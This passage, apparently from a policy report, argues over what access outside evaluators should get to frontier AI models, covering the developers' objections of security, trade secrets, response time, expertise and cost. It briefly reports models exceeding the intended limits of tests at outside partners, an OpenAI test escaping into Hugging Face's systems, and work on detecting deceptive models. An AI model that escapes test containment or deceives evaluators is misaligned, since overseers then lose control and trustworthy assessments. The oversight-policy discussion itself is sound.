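The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, can't require a developer to admit anyone unless Congress passes it. To give evaluators usable access, a law would need to cover who may enter, what they may do with the model, and how much computing they get.

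### Developers' objections

Security is the developers' best argument, and recent events have strengthened it. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. The testers were using special configurations, some with weaker safeguards, to measure what the models could do. METR has had an API key stolen. An outside group with a few dozen staff can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can.

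OpenAI's own test escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July, so keeping evaluation inside the company doesn't prevent accidents. Small evaluators' weak security is a good reason to make them work on well-guarded machines, with short-lived passwords and logs of what they do, but not to refuse them access. Evaluators should not have to pay for this protection, because a small group that had to build its own secure facility would have little money left for tests.

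Developers also worry about trade secrets. Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion, which makes the company's claim more credible without revealing how it trains its models. This works best for narrow questions, such as whether a training run rewarded deception. For broader judgements, readers will want to see the evidence too. A developer may also fear that an evaluator will take what it learns to a competitor, and OpenAI's arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These are sensible, provided they don't stop evaluators from working with several companies.

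Companies also want time to respond. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. A short, fixed delay is reasonable for a dangerous flaw, but it makes less sense for a finding about weak management, which gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

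Another argument is that outsiders know less about a model than the people who built it. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but can't replace it. Apollo Research agrees that developers know far more about their own training runs, but thinks finding deceptive models takes different skills from building good ones. An outside group can also compare several developers, if enough of them give it access.

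Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. If OpenAI's computing costs it about a fifth of list prices, the computing for Apollo Research's pilot, estimated at $1.2 million, would cost it roughly $240,000 to provide. The staff time could also be modest. METR held about 15 interviews during its assessment of Anthropic, and if each had taken three employees two hours, the total would have been about 90 hours. Preparing records, vetting visitors and reviewing drafts would add to this, perhaps several times over, but the expense would still be small compared with the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation capacity.

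The burden would be much heavier for a smaller developer, which might have no spare processors and only a handful of people who understand its training system, all of them busy before a release. A law could scale the required access to a company's revenue and let smaller companies pay for the computing from a common fund. But if a small company built a model as capable as those of the leading developers, it should get help paying for an audit rather than an exemption.
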